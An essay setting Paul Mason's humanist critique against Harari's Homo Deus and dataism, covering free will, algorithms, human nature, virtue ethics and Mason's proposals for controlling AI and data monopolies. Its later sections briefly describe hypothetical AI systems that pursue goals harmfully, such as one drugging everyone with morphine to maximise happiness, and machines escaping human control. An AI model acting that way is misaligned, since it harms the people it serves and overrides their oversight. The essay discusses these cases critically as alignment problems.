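# Paul Mason's critique of Yuval Noah Harari's Homo Deus and dataism

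## What does Harari forecast in Homo Deus, and what is dataism?

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian whose book *Homo Deus* (2016) describes a future in which people hand their decisions to computers and lose their central place in the world. In *Clear Bright Future* (2019), the British journalist Paul Mason calls this thinking fatalistic, argues that the political left must reject it, and criticises Harari by name for denying free will. They disagree because Mason holds that humans share a nature that enables them to free themselves, while Harari reports that biologists have looked for a free agent inside humans and found none.

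The Sydney Review of Books notes that Harari trained as a medieval military historian, then turned to large-scale history with *Sapiens*. Its sequel, *Homo Deus*, starts from the claim that humanity has largely brought famine, plague and war under control and will next pursue immortality, happiness and godlike powers. Most of the argument, though, is about what science and technology will do to humanism, the view that human beings are the source of meaning and authority.

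Harari treats humanism as a religion, by which he means any all-encompassing story that gives human laws and values superhuman legitimacy. Derek Sivers quotes this definition in his notes on *Homo Deus*. In a February 2017 talk, the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), Harari said that medieval Europeans looked to God for answers, through scripture and priests, but that over the last two or three centuries people came to look to their own feelings. Under liberal humanism, which gives authority to the free choices and feelings of individuals, voters decide who governs, customers decide what makes a good car, and two men in love do no wrong if both are happy and they harm nobody. Harari argues in the book that this view rests on three assumptions: that each person has one undivided self, that this self is free, and that it knows its own feelings better than any outsider could. He sets out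 to show that the first two are false and that the third soon will be.

### The argument step by step

Homo Deus, as quoted in Public Discourse, defines an algorithm as "a methodical set of steps" for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions. Harari applies the word to animals as well as computers. In one of his examples, a baboon sees bananas within reach and a lion nearby, and has to weigh the risk of hunger against the risk of the lion. It has no numbers to work with, and Harari says its empty stomach, fear and watering mouth are the calculation. It feels the answer too, as its hairs rise and its muscles tense, and it charges. Natural selection shaped how baboons weigh such risks, since those that judged them badly left fewer young. Harari attributes 99 per cent of human decisions to algorithms of this kind.

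In *The rise of the useless class*, an extract from the book, Harari (2017) argues against human uniqueness from three principles. First, every animal, including *Homo sapiens*, is an assemblage of organic algorithms. Second, a calculation does not depend on the material of the calculator, so two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic. Third, there is therefore no reason to think that organic algorithms can do anything that computers will never match. The argument works if calculation is the only thing an organism does that matters, so it depends entirely on the first principle. Harari also points to failed predictions. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who studied the job market, gave truck driving as an example of a job that nobody could automate in the foreseeable future, and ten years later Google and Tesla were automating it.

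Harari sees no room for a free self if a person is an assembly of algorithms. His best illustration is the robo-rat. Sanjiv Talwar of the State University of New York and other researchers implanted electrodes in the sensory and reward areas of rats' brains and steered the animals by remote control, up ladders and off heights that rats normally avoid. As Harari tells it, the rat feels no coercion. When Talwar presses a switch, the rat wants to turn left, so it does. The experiment suggests that an animal can do exactly what it wants even when something else has produced the desire. Harari thinks this is true of every desire, but the experiment doesn't prove that ordinary desires are unfree, since nobody ordinarily controls them remotely.

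Harari also finds no single self that makes a person's choices. He distinguishes an experiencing self, which lives from moment to moment, from a narrating self, which makes up the story of a life. Calum Chace, in *Week Three*, quotes a case where the two conflict. The narrating self resolves at New Year to diet and go to the gym, but a week later the experiencing self asks a digital assistant to turn on the television and order pizza. It is unclear which self the assistant should obey.

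Harari thinks liberalism is threatened by devices and institutions that make no allowance for free will, though he does not expect such puzzles to topple it by themselves. In his account, these devices and institutions are spreading because intelligence is separating from consciousness. Until recently only conscious beings could drive a taxi or diagnose a disease, but a computer can do this work without feeling anything. Nor does it need the full range of human abilities. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to shape flint, find edible mushrooms and track down a mammoth, whereas a taxi driver or a cardiologist does specialized work that does not require most human abilities.

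The same machines can also analyze the people who use them. In the Carnegie Council talk, Harari stressed that people will trust an algorithm that is imperfect if it decides better than the average person, who often chooses careers and spouses badly. Drivers who ignored Google Maps and sat in traffic learned to distrust their own sense of direction. Amazon's e-reader already recorded which pages people read quickly and where they stopped reading, and Harari thought that within five to ten years it could probably also record their blood pressure and heart rate. Medicine had gone furthest in relying on algorithms. In *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, Harari (2016) cites the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned from a genetic test in 2013 that she carried a dangerous mutation and had preventive surgery although she was not ill.

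As people find that algorithms give good advice, they leave more decisions to them. Harari suggests that systems such as Google's may begin as oracles, which answer questions, then become agents, which act for the user, and finally sovereigns, which make decisions themselves. Meanwhile, most people would lose their bargaining power. Twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, built schools and hospitals because they needed millions of soldiers and workers. The best armies now rely on drones, cyber warfare and small numbers of specialists, and Harari thinks the civilian economy may go the same way. People who add nothing to a society's prosperity or power would form an unemployable "useless class", and elites would have little reason to keep paying for its health and education. Wealth might become concentrated among the few who own the algorithms, or even belong to the algorithms themselves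 if lawmakers came to treat them as legal persons, as they already treat companies such as Toyota.

Harari takes his figures on automation from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimate which jobs computers could take over. They put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk, and give a probability of 99 per cent for telemarketers and 0.7 per cent for archaeologists. Harari makes a stronger claim, that there is a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers will have lost their jobs by 2033.

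### John or Paul

One passage of *Homo Deus* illustrates nearly the whole argument. John and Paul are both courting a user, who likes each in a different way, cannot choose, and asks Google. Google replies that it has read the user's emails, recorded the phone calls, and can show second-by-second graphs of heart rate, blood pressure and sugar level from every date with either man. It knows John and Paul just as well. Based on this data and statistics about millions of relationships, it recommends John, with an 87 per cent probability that the user will be more satisfied with him in the long run.

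The graphs assume that organisms are algorithms, since they could reveal something about love only if love is a bodily process that instruments can follow. The better advice comes from a program that has never loved anybody, which illustrates the separation of intelligence from consciousness. The claim to superior knowledge is boldest in the next lines, where Harari has Google add that it knows the user dislikes the answer and was secretly hoping for Paul, who is more handsome. The user's "biochemical algorithms", which evolved on the African savannah, give looks a weight of 35 per cent in rating a mate, but according to Google's statistics, looks have only a 14 per cent impact on the long-term success of a relationship. The scene treats the wish for Paul as the result of a calculation with a known bias, with no inner self behind it that could contest Google's answer. The user hands over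 authority voluntarily in the opening words by asking Google the question. The scene leaves out only humans' loss of economic and military usefulness.

Harari invented the figures for the story, and real instruments may not be able to produce similar ones. In Utopia or Dystopia's *Yuval Harari Drinks the Kool Aid* (2017), Rick Searle answers the passage with the work of the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who points out that physiologists have never found a direct correlation between a bodily state and an emotion. Anger can take different physical forms in different people, and in the same person at different times. If so, a graph of the user's pulse on a date with Paul would reveal little about what the user felt. The objection applies more to the sensors than to the emails and the records of other couples, which a system might use to predict satisfaction without measuring anyone's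 heartbeat.

The example is also more humanist than it looks. Google is predicting what will satisfy the user, so human feelings still determine what counts as a good answer, and Google chooses only the means. Harari has to go further to reach a creed in which human feelings no longer determine what counts as good.

### Techno-humanism and dataism

Harari expects the new religions to come from Silicon Valley, and he describes two. Techno-humanists accept that *Homo sapiens* has run its course and want to use technology to create a superior model, *Homo deus*, so that human wishes remain central. Harari thinks this position undermines itself, because humanists treat the human will as the highest authority on what to do, and people who can redesign their will can no longer use it as the standard for judging designs. Chace quotes Harari's summary: "no matter what our will says, we can always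 make it say something else." Harari also quotes a woman named Sally who took part in an experiment with electrodes that silenced her self-doubt, and who longed for weeks afterwards to put them on again. Deciding whether the doubting voice was part of her true will or an obstacle to it would require some further wish, which engineers could also adjust.

Dataists do not judge value by a human standard at all. In a passage from the book reproduced by LitCharts, Harari defines dataism as the belief that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on how much it contributes to data processing. On this view, *King Lear* and a flu virus are both patterns of data that can be analysed with the same tools. Economies also process data, and Harari suggests that capitalism won the Cold War because distributed processing works better than centralised processing when technology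 changes fast.

Harari argues that dataism began as a neutral scientific theory and is turning into a religion with commandments. Dataists should produce and consume ever more information, and connect everything to the system, including refrigerators, chickens in their coops and people who would rather stay out. The greatest sin is to block the flow of information. In the dataist view, humans were special for as long as they were the most sophisticated data processors, and they lose that status when something better arrives. Their remaining task is to build the "Internet-of-All-Things" and merge into it.

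Harari also uses the word more loosely. In the Carnegie Council talk, he describes dataism as the worldview that "invests authority in data", and he counts letting Amazon choose a book as a first step towards it. The difference matters because a person can follow Google Maps all day without believing anything about the universe. In the book, Harari also denies that dataism is anti-humanist, since dataists have nothing against human experiences but think these have no value in themselves.

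### Endorsement, prediction or warning

Harari does not endorse dataism. When the interviewer in Noema's *Human History 'Will End When Men Become Gods'* suggested that he wanted humanity to go with the flow, he replied: "I'm not saying singularity or dataism are good." (The singularity, for Harari, is the point beyond which human imagination fails.) He also said there was a good chance that the supreme authority of algorithms would be a myth that people would obey anyway. In the book, he introduces the doctrine that organisms are algorithms with "You may not agree", though he goes on to call it "current scientific dogma". LitLovers' *Discussion Questions* cites his concession on page 399 that perhaps humans are not algorithms after all. Harari also says a critical examination of dataism is likely to be the century's most urgent political and economic project.

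It is harder to tell whether Harari predicts dataism's victory. Michael Shermer's review in The American Scholar, *More Than Human*, quotes the book's disclaimer that its scenarios are "possibilities rather than prophecies". Harari closed the 2017 talk by insisting that technology "is never deterministic". He showed a photograph of Korea at night, bright in the south and black in the north, where people with the same history and technology had made different choices. Taking questions minutes later, he said that artificial intelligence would fundamentally change the job market and called this "a prediction I'm willing to stand behind".

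Reviewers noticed that Harari wavers over whether he is predicting the future. Publishers Weekly's review of *Homo Deus* says that he disclaims prophecy but then "builds a strong case for a very specific outcome". Public Discourse notes that he presents humanity's future projects as a way of discussing present choices, yet credits the war against death with "irresistible momentum".

The book's caveats and its momentum fit together best if it is read as both a conditional forecast and a warning. On this reading, Harari warns that liberal humanism will weaken if people keep building such systems and trusting them. People can still choose otherwise, but he offers little guidance on how. Speaking in 2017 of the Bangladeshi textile workers whom automation might ruin, he admitted, "I don't have a solution."

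Harari also argues that dataism could take over the world even if it is false, because he thinks Christianity and communism gained enormous power despite their factual mistakes. Proving that organisms are not algorithms would therefore refute dataism without refuting his forecast.

Homo Deus ends with three questions. Are organisms just algorithms, and is life just data processing? Which is more valuable, intelligence or consciousness? What will happen to society, politics and daily life when unconscious but highly intelligent algorithms know people better than they know themselves? Public Discourse objects to the wording of the last question, arguing that a book about choices would have asked whether anyone wants to live in such a society.

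## What does Mason object to in this forecast?

Mason attacked Harari most directly in The Irish Times' *Paul Mason: the manifesto of a Marxist snowflake* (2019), an interview he gave when *Clear Bright Future* came out. He criticised Steven Pinker, a psychologist known for optimism about human progress, but said his "number-one enemy" among "airport-book people" was Harari, because of "his claim that we are 'already algorithms'". Mason thinks a folk religion of fatalism has taken hold of Western societies, and he said that Harari "has become the pope of it".

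In the book, Mason also criticises Harari for denying free will. But he mostly attacks a much broader current he calls antihumanism, meaning any view that denies a common human nature, human agency or a reason to rank humans above machines. In *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms* (2019), an extract from the book, he finds the idea that "humanity is already over" everywhere from the far right to the academic left, and from Silicon Valley to the headquarters of the Chinese Communist Party. He criticises "machine worship" and "machine control", a state in which people let automated systems make the important decisions in their lives. He does not mention Harari in the extract, and dataism is Harari's term rather than his.

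The remark about algorithms is fair but limited. Inference quotes the sentence "Organisms are algorithms" from *Homo Deus*. The comparison to the papacy is less apt, since Harari presents this claim as the dogma of scientists and allows that it may be wrong. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Harari says he is neither a prophet nor a guru, and warns that people who think somebody has all the answers "renounce their freedom".

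Harari makes claims about what humans are and what will happen to them, and says less about what would be good and what anyone should do. Mason often attacks all of these together. They need separate treatment, because an argument that weakens one may not weaken the others.

### Machines as human tools

Mason thinks that people who liken reality to a computer have turned a tool into an object of awe. Kevin Anderson's *Paul Mason's Socialist Humanist Manifesto* quotes him calling this "mysticism about machines" and describing a "new mysticism of science" as among the strongest supports of antihumanism. Mason appeals instead to Galileo and Adam Smith, who saw machines as human inventions whose workings anyone could explain. He also offers a materialist theory of information. According to the review in P2P Foundation's *Radical Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century*, he builds it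 from modern science and Marx's labour theory of value, which traces the value of goods to the work of making them. He wants to challenge technology companies that treat their products as something above the material world.

In the extract, Mason defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for solving a problem, "devised by a human and written down". At border control, for example, officers let a traveller in if the traveller's fingerprints match those on file, and ask more questions if they don't. Harari's baboon can't be an algorithm under this definition, because nobody wrote its instructions. The two men's disagreement over whether people are "already algorithms" is therefore partly about what the word means, and neither can settle it just by choosing a definition.

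The human origin of a comparison also doesn't count against it. People built pumps before they understood the heart, but the heart does pump blood. To refute Harari, Mason would have to show where the comparison with computers fails, for instance by finding something in feeling or deciding that no set of steps could capture. Lisa Feldman Barrett's work on emotion is a stronger objection to the story of John and Paul than any history of machines.

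A bigger difficulty for Mason is that people can lose control of things they have made, as he argues at length. For two centuries, he writes in the extract, factory owners moved workers "to the side" of production, where they watched machines that had temporary and limited autonomy. He sees computers as a continuation of windmills and cotton-spinning machines, but thinks humanity may step aside for good once machines "can give themselves instructions". By his own definition, such instructions would no longer be algorithms, since no human would have devised them. Copray (2021) reports Mason's fear that people who lost control to AI would never regain it. Penguin's announcement of a launch event, *Clear Bright Future* (2019), describes possible machines whose existence "will wipe out human claim to agency, rights and consciousness".

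That is as bleak as anything in *Homo Deus*. The charge of mysticism is about what humans and machines are, and it gives no reason to expect a different future from the one Harari describes.

### Free will and rights

Mason believes that human rights must rest on something all humans share. In a passage that the P2P Foundation review quotes from the book, he says that a transgender activist in London, a factory worker in Guangdong and a Kanak teenager fighting for the independence of New Caledonia all have "a universal quality from which inalienable human rights derive". If people are assemblies of algorithms with no power to choose, it is hard to see what that quality could be, or why a government should respect a voter's choice more than a machine's output.

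Anderson quotes Mason's summary of the view Mason opposes, which is that human freedom is already limited and that once computers outstrip brains "free will is going to become impossible". Harari's position differs somewhat, because he thinks free will in the traditional sense never existed. On his view, computers could not abolish it, but they might let somebody exploit its absence.

Mason and Harari agree more here than Mason's tone suggests, since both think liberal humanism needs a belief in free will. Mason concludes that people must defend that belief, while Harari thinks it is false and has argued since *Homo Deus* that it is also dangerous.

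Harari made that case in his 2018 essay "The myth of freedom". In a passage quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), he imagines a reader who insists that nobody will ever "hack the human spirit", because human choices come from free will. Harari answers that dismissing the challenge will only make this reader more vulnerable to it. In his answers to frequently asked questions, he explains that hacking people means understanding them better than they understand themselves, and so being able to predict and steer what they feel and decide. This takes biological knowledge and a great deal of data and computing power. In his view, people who believe they freely chose a product, a spouse or a politician see no reason to investigate the forces that shaped their choice. This did little harm in the time of Socrates, when nobody else could look inside them either,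 but companies and governments are now trying to.

The advice is sound whether or not Harari is right about free will, because people with free will can be fooled too. Mason shares the worry behind it. He says in Huck's *Paul Mason on robots, revolt & why capitalism is fucked* that most people have no idea how much power somebody gains over them by "knowing 5,000 things" about them. The blogger at Why Evolution Is True is less alarmed and doubts that governments will be engineering people's feelings even this century, partly because Harari doesn't explain clearly how they would do it. Harari also says that believers in free will are the easiest people to manipulate. Psychologists could test this claim, but he cites no study that has tested it.

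In his reply, Harari does not yet say what rights would be based on. He argues in the essay that accepting determinism, the claim that prior causes fix human choices, can strengthen liberal society, partly by making people curious about where their thoughts come from. Elsewhere he proposes using suffering to judge the stories that societies live by. A wounded soldier suffers and so does a cow parted from her calf, but a nation or a bank does not. That standard would give people a claim to protection without appealing to free will, but not obviously a claim to govern themselves, because people could be kept from suffering without being free. Talking to Michael Brooks in *Popular Front 2.0*, Mason imagines asking an AI to run society for the greatest happiness of the greatest number, and predicts that it would invent an aerosol of morphine and squirt it up everyone's nose.

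Harari does value a kind of freedom, which he says people "must struggle for" and gain more of as they come to understand what drives their desires. A person whose every thought had a cause could still gain this freedom, and could also reason in Mason's sense, by making "conscious, reversible choices" between actions. A right to self-government might rest on these capacities, in which case it would not depend on whether determinism is true. Mason's objection is strongest as a claim about what would be good, because a society that stopped believing in agency might well stop protecting it. But a belief's usefulness is not evidence that it is true, so the objection does not count against Harari's account of the brain.

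### From markets to machines

Mason's most original argument is about why anyone would accept control by machines. In the extract, he asks readers to imagine a machine that could run the country better than the government and think more logically than any human. He asks whether they would let it make all the important decisions in their lives and change their behaviour to anticipate its decisions. He hopes they would scorn the idea, then asks them to replace "machine" with "market". For three decades, he says, millions of people have let market forces run their lives and overrule their democratic rights, and economics has served as the religion of this machine. On his website's page for *Clear Bright Future*, Mason calls free-market economics "a gateway drug" to a fatalist and antihumanist culture.

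Mason thinks the habit of obedience changed people's characters. In The Beaver's *Paul Mason wants to Make Humanism Great Again*, he recalls that when his father went on strike in the 1970s, the factory's owner negotiated with the workers and handed out beers. In his view, people of that generation were experts in collaborating, while their children learned to compete, often as self-employed workers, and to think of themselves in terms of assets and liabilities. The children also learned that crises pass, because central banks rescue the system each time. Mason calls the result the neoliberal self, after neoliberalism, the policy of forcing market behaviour into every part of life. He told Brooks that such people have been hollowed out. When a machine one day asks on what basis they demand the right to control it, he expects them to answer, "well, we see your point".

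This may explain why a belief in the authority of machines appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Someone who learned to defer by living in a market economy may still be right that a navigation app finds the quickest route. Harari's explanation is simpler. He thinks people follow such advice because it tends to work. If he is right, they should trust machines most where the machines perform best. Mason's account suggests that trust should be highest where markets have been dominant longest, but he doesn't compare countries or generations to test this.

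Mason told Brooks that until about 1776 nearly every generation was born into a controlling society in which people thought everything was fixed in advance. Deference to a higher power is evidently much older than neoliberalism, so his own history also makes the market's role look less special. Mason answers that people have usually found ways around the controls they were born into, but could now lose the culture of resistance, in which he includes the Enlightenment. This claim is more modest and easier to believe than the one about gateway drugs.

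The comparison with markets makes Harari's forecast more plausible. If decades of practice have taught people to obey one impersonal system, they are more likely to obey the next. Mason disagrees with Harari about how this habit arose. He insists that neoliberalism was a set of policies that governments imposed and can reverse. In Harari's account, people gradually come to follow good advice without anyone imposing it, so there is no obvious policy to undo.

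### Fatalism and warning

Mason's remaining objection is that people who hear that humanity is finished will not organise to save it. In *The Last Optimist of the British Left*, Daniel Beatty Garcia quotes Mason's description of fatalism as a state in which people "can't imagine their own actions producing better outcomes". According to Garcia, the forms of fatalism Mason identifies include structuralist Marxism, the neoliberal claim that history has ended, and the determinism of some neuroscientists.

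Harari's views about free will don't make him a fatalist, though, because determinism and fatalism are different doctrines. A driver who brakes out of fright may have had no choice, but the braking still prevents the crash. Similarly, Harari can deny that people choose freely and still hold that their choices will determine what becomes of AI. In his answers to frequently asked questions, he says he describes the most dangerous scenarios "in the hope that we can prevent them". He also sketches a good outcome, in which the profits of automation pay for better services and education, and citizens use surveillance to keep their governments honest.

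Readers may still come away feeling helpless, whatever Harari intends. The German philosopher Gernot Böhme wrote a critical essay on Harari, and an introduction to it says he shows that myths of humanity's demise through technology leave people "mystified, even paralyzed". The topics listed for Next Big Idea Club's *UNSTOPPABLE US*, a podcast interview with Harari, include the idea that AI is the first technology that can take power away from humans. In Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, he says that "we have absolutely no idea how the world will look in 30 years". This suggests he doesn't think the future is settled, but a reader could agree with him and still feel powerless.

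Mason told Garcia a story from 2019 as evidence that a sense of powerlessness keeps people from acting. Several thousand people were protesting outside Parliament in London after the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had suspended it. They were crammed onto a pavement beside a large, nearly empty field that the authorities had set aside for broadcasters. Eventually some of them lifted the barriers and everybody went in. Mason could feel the crowd realise that it could do this and that the police would not stop it. The story illustrates well how people overestimate the obstacles they face, but it isn't evidence of how *Homo Deus* affects its readers. A warning can also move people to act, and Mason relies on this himself when he opens his own book by describing a threat to the whole of humanism and hopes that readers will respond with "acts of defiance".

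A better question for Harari is whom his warnings are supposed to move. He worried about this when The New York Times (2018) asked why Silicon Valley's chief executives loved him if he was describing the harm they did. One possibility, he said, was that "my message is not threatening". In *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, Immerwahr later asked whether Harari's alarm about AI helps anybody avoid its dangers. Harari says the problem lies in the technology's dangerous potential, and that no group of people should count as mortal enemies. Mason names authoritarian politicians, the corporations that watch their users, and an elite cut off from the societies it lives off as his opponents. He wants allies to fight them, including liberals and any conservatives who will defend the rule of law.

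Mason and Harari would still disagree about what to do even if they agreed about the brain and the next thirty years. Harari's approach of warning everyone makes sense if the companies building AI would change course once they understood the danger. But if they profit from the danger, somebody has to force them to change, and Harari doesn't identify who should do that.

### Why Mason blames the academic left

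Mason groups Harari, who takes his evidence from laboratory rats, with French philosophers because he thinks they all leave human beings no part in making decisions. He starts with Louis Althusser, the French Marxist who described history as "a process without a subject". Althusser saw people as components of a social mechanism, not its makers, and Mason remarks that "machine" would be an accurate substitute for Althusser's phrase. As Anderson relates, Althusser still wanted a revolution, and kept what Mason calls an "escape hatch": a small party of intellectuals and advanced workers would shake the masses out of their passivity.

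Mason next blames Michel Foucault, who studied how institutions and systems of knowledge shape people. Mason argues that Foucault kept the idea of a process without a subject but rejected class, capital and finally the possibility of knowing the world. He traces this thinking on to posthumanists such as Donna Haraway, author of *A Cyborg Manifesto*, who holds that humans are already part machine. The posthumanists hoped to end the ranking of humans above other beings, but Mason thinks they deprived the left of any answer to people who enjoy ranking humans against one another, or to the owners of the algorithms. In *If Brexit's the worst thing that happens to Britain, I'll be relieved*, published in The Beaver, he says that anyone who wants to claim a right to control machines needs a theory of human beings, and that social science departments let theirs go out of fashion.

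He also blames postmodernists for damaging belief in truth. In the Irish Times interview, he gives the example of a mother limping out of a shell hole in Syria after a bomb has killed her child, while somebody on Twitter calls the scene the work of a "crisis actor". Mason says that postmodernism prepared the ground for this, though he gives no evidence that the ideas spread from universities to Twitter. This part of the charge also doesn't apply to Harari, who calls money, nations and corporations fictions in order to distinguish them from reality, and considers suffering the most real thing in the world.

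The writer Eliane Glaser replied that Mason misreads the postmodernists, and some of his own remarks support her. He told Brooks that markets had made people what Foucault predicted, "eminently governable". Foucault had therefore described the danger that Mason fears, and describing how power moulds people does not mean approving of it. The reviewer on the P2P Foundation's site, who admires the book, has doubts about a later part of the intellectual lineage Mason traces. Mason extends it to recent philosophers who put humans and objects on the same causal level, including Bruno Latour, who wrote that Louis Pasteur could be understood as an event that happened to yeast. The reviewer agrees that most of these thinkers are antihumanists but points out that they openly oppose postmodernism, and would rather have them as allies against people who deny that there is a reality to argue about.

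## What does Mason offer instead, and does it hold up?

Mason wants people to have an answer ready if a machine ever asks by what right they control it. His own answer starts from the young Karl Marx's account of human nature in his 1844 notebooks. Marx called humans "species-beings", meaning that their distinctive activity is free, conscious and cooperative. Neil Rogachevsky, who rejects most of *Clear Bright Future* in The American Interest, fairly summarises the idea as the claim that humans are the only animals that work for others they may never meet. Under capitalism, workers lose control of what they make. In Marx's day the factory owner took the product, and Mason thinks financial firms and technology companies now do something similar through systems that outsiders can't inspect.

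Mason believes later science supports Marx. He told The Beaver that humans evolved "by complete accident" to be engineers, "imagineers", linguists and co-operators. According to the P2P Foundation review, he relies on Michael Tomasello, who studies how humans differ from other great apes, for the view that people developed language and culture mainly to organise collaboration. People have kept changing both ever since, so Mason concludes that human nature has a history as well as a biology, telling Garcia that "there is a human essence, and that essence is to change ourselves."

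This definition can't justify keeping anyone at the bottom, because it treats human nature as a capacity for change. That answers the many people on the left who distrust talk of human nature because conservatives use it to defend inequality. Mason also has a reply to people who think humanism is a European creed. In a passage Anderson quotes, he counts the mathematics, jurisprudence and even the algorithms of the medieval Islamic world among the achievements he is defending.

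But Harari's techno-humanists could accept the same definition. An engineer who rewires human desires is also changing human nature, so Mason needs a way to say which changes are good. He asks readers to make "a conscious choice" to answer no when asked whether they are already posthuman. A choice would not normally settle a question of fact, but in Mason's theory people partly decide what they are.

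### Are the human traits unique?

Mason lists traits he considers unique to humans: constant learning together with consciousness and reason, imagining a thing before making it, living in ordered groups, and language. Most of the list comes from Marx, who wrote in *Capital* that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by imagining a building before constructing it.

Stated so briefly, the traits don't separate humans from animals very well. Closer to Truth's *on our own the lonely species* notes that researchers have documented tool use, self-recognition in mirrors and cultural transmission in apes, whales, birds, fish and even some invertebrates. Whether other animals have language or art remains contested. Mason acknowledges that chimpanzees and baboons also live in groups, and his fuller descriptions of the human traits are narrower. He says humans can deliberately change the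 hierarchies they live in or reject hierarchy altogether, and that they use language to imagine how the world might be different. This version is easier to defend, because chimpanzees can overthrow a dominant male but aren't known to propose abolishing the position. Anderson, who supports Mason's project, still wanted more on what humans share with other animals.

Current AI is a harder test. Language models converse and invent imaginary worlds. Coding agents plan a job, build the tools they need and then do it, and groups of agents can divide up a task, with one directing the others. A model does most of its learning before its release, though it can pick up a new task from a few examples. Consciousness is the most likely remaining difference, since nobody has shown that any AI system is conscious, but there is no agreed test for it. Harari also expects the economy to stop rewarding consciousness.

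Mason's case for human rights depends on all humans having the traits, whether or not anything else has them. A factory worker in Guangdong loses nothing if a dolphin or a program has them as well. But a newborn baby can't reason or plan, and a person with advanced dementia may no longer be able to. Mason could reply that both belong to a species with these abilities, but then he would have to explain why belonging to a species matters so much.

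People also can refuse to be ruled by machines without being unique, just as Norwegians can govern Norway without having some quality that Swedes lack. Ruling over a machine that learned, reasoned, imagined and spoke would be harder to justify, because by Mason's own list it would have a claim to freedom. His theory is therefore a better argument against machines controlling people than for people controlling machines.

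Mason tries to supply that right by giving humans a purpose. In *A Radical Defence of the Human Being*, a talk at the Greenbelt festival, he called them a species with a telos, the Greek word for an end or goal, and said they could free themselves through technology and human development. A machine that wanted nothing would have no such project. But if humans evolved by accident, evolution didn't set them this goal, and being able to pursue it doesn't show that they should, so Mason needs an ethics to justify it.

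### Virtues for people and values for machines

Mason chooses virtue ethics, drawing on Aristotle and on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who revived Aristotle's approach in *After Virtue* (1981) and argued that people learn the virtues through shared practices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* compares the main ethical theories using the case of somebody who needs help. A utilitarian helps because it will produce the most well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist because it is charitable or benevolent.

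Mason told The Beaver that utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty don't answer the question "what should a human being be like?" He said Friedrich Nietzsche does answer it, but that computers programmed with Nietzsche's philosophy would "assume they're the Superman and destroy you". That leaves Aristotle, and Anderson describes the resulting ethic as one of helping human beings to realise their full potential within a community.

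Mason says he wants readers to become "intelligent clients for moral philosophy", and he doesn't offer them a finished system. He considers Aristotle's original virtues those of a warrior state and prefers to speak of "reflexes". Socialist Standard's review *Not So Radical* (2020) calls his closing chapter, on how to live an "anti-fascist life", pretty vague.

Jonnie Wolf objects that Mason leaves out duty-based ethics. Mason partly answers this in his remarks to The Beaver, where he says he would put "modules" of utilitarianism and Kant's eternal rules inside a larger vision of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty-based ethics can each make room for virtues, consequences and rules. But Mason's modules will sometimes conflict. Suppose a hospital's AI could save more patients by secretly reading everyone's private messages for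 early signs of illness. Utilitarianism would probably permit this, while Kant's rules would forbid it, and Mason doesn't say how his larger vision would settle the conflict. This is a serious gap for a defender of inalienable rights, which are supposed to hold even when breaking them would do some good.

In the book, Mason claims that no other ethics can give people collective control over thinking machines. The claim is more convincing about the people than about the machines, because citizens who have thought about what a good life involves are better placed to tell companies what to build. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Needs Aristotle* similarly recommends Aristotle as an alternative to ideologies that promote economic growth or try to satisfy as many preferences as possible. On his website, Mason says that safety standards and prudent regulation aren't enough without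 something close to a shared moral philosophy.

He also wants to build values into the machines. In the extract from the book, he warns that unless people programme intelligent machines "to achieve human values", the machines will have the values of Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Mark O'Connell (2019), in *Life after capitalism*, reports that Mason relies here on the view of the AI safety researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI will behave like a sociopath unless it has "socialising and humanising objectives".

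Wolf thinks Mason underrates value alignment, the problem of giving an AI system goals and values that lead to good outcomes for people, and the criticism is fair. Mason blames utilitarianism for his imaginary AI that sprays everyone with morphine, but other goals can go wrong in the same way. An AI told to make people brave might surround them with danger. Developers also train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing in values line by line, so they have to find out afterwards what a system has learned. If they chose Aristotle's ethics as the goal, they would still have to work out how to train a system to follow it.

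In a passage quoted by Peter Taaffe in *Socialism or pessimism* (2019), Mason says that a safe, socially controlled AI could serve as a "safety net" against dangerous ones belonging to states and unreliable companies. But building the safe AI would require solving the alignment problem. O'Connell accuses Mason of "magical thinking" about AI and says he barely explains how well-programmed machines would abolish class divisions. Although O'Connell thinks Mason takes the safety researchers too seriously and Wolf thinks he doesn't take their problem seriously enough, both doubt that good results would follow so easily from good values.

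### Controlling the machines and their owners

Mason's political programme is more concrete. He told Big Issue North that people should demand that private monopolies that hoard information be broken up and replaced with non-profit companies or public utilities. Individuals would regain control over their data, and everyone would receive a basic income to make up for the automation of jobs. Jamie Maxwell writes in a review for The Herald that Mason also wants much tougher regulation and insists that AI must never become fully autonomous. Mason suggested to Brooks that the law could also limit "nudging", the use of behavioural economics to steer people's choices.

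Mason wants the public to have its say early. In *Paul Mason on the Human Future*, the notes to a podcast interview, David Runciman and Catherine Carr ask how to raise ethical questions before engineers build something. Mason has discussed one possible answer, "virtual faculties" in which universities would bring their engineers together with experts in law and medical ethics. He told The Beaver that people in AI often say, in effect, that ethics is interesting, but that they have just built a killer robot while others were discussing it.

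Mason's proposals on data fit his diagnosis best. If a company has power over people because it knows thousands of things about them, it will have less power when they can withhold those things, whether or not they have free will. Breaking up the monopolies might achieve less by itself, since ten small companies can profile their users as closely as one large one can. That is a reason to prefer public utilities, but these could give governments easier access to personal data, and Mason's worst example of surveillance is the Chinese state. His programme would therefore need strong protections against governments as well as companies.

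Rogachevsky sees a related weakness in Mason's view of human nature. Mason borrows from Aristotle the idea that humans are social, but Rogachevsky points out that Aristotle also called them political animals, who argue endlessly and compete for mastery. "Human control" of AI means control by particular humans, some of whom will want to rule the others. Mason recognizes this desire in the authoritarian leaders he opposes, but Rogachevsky doubts that it would disappear along with capitalism. If he is right, the people who run Mason's public utilities will also need oversight.

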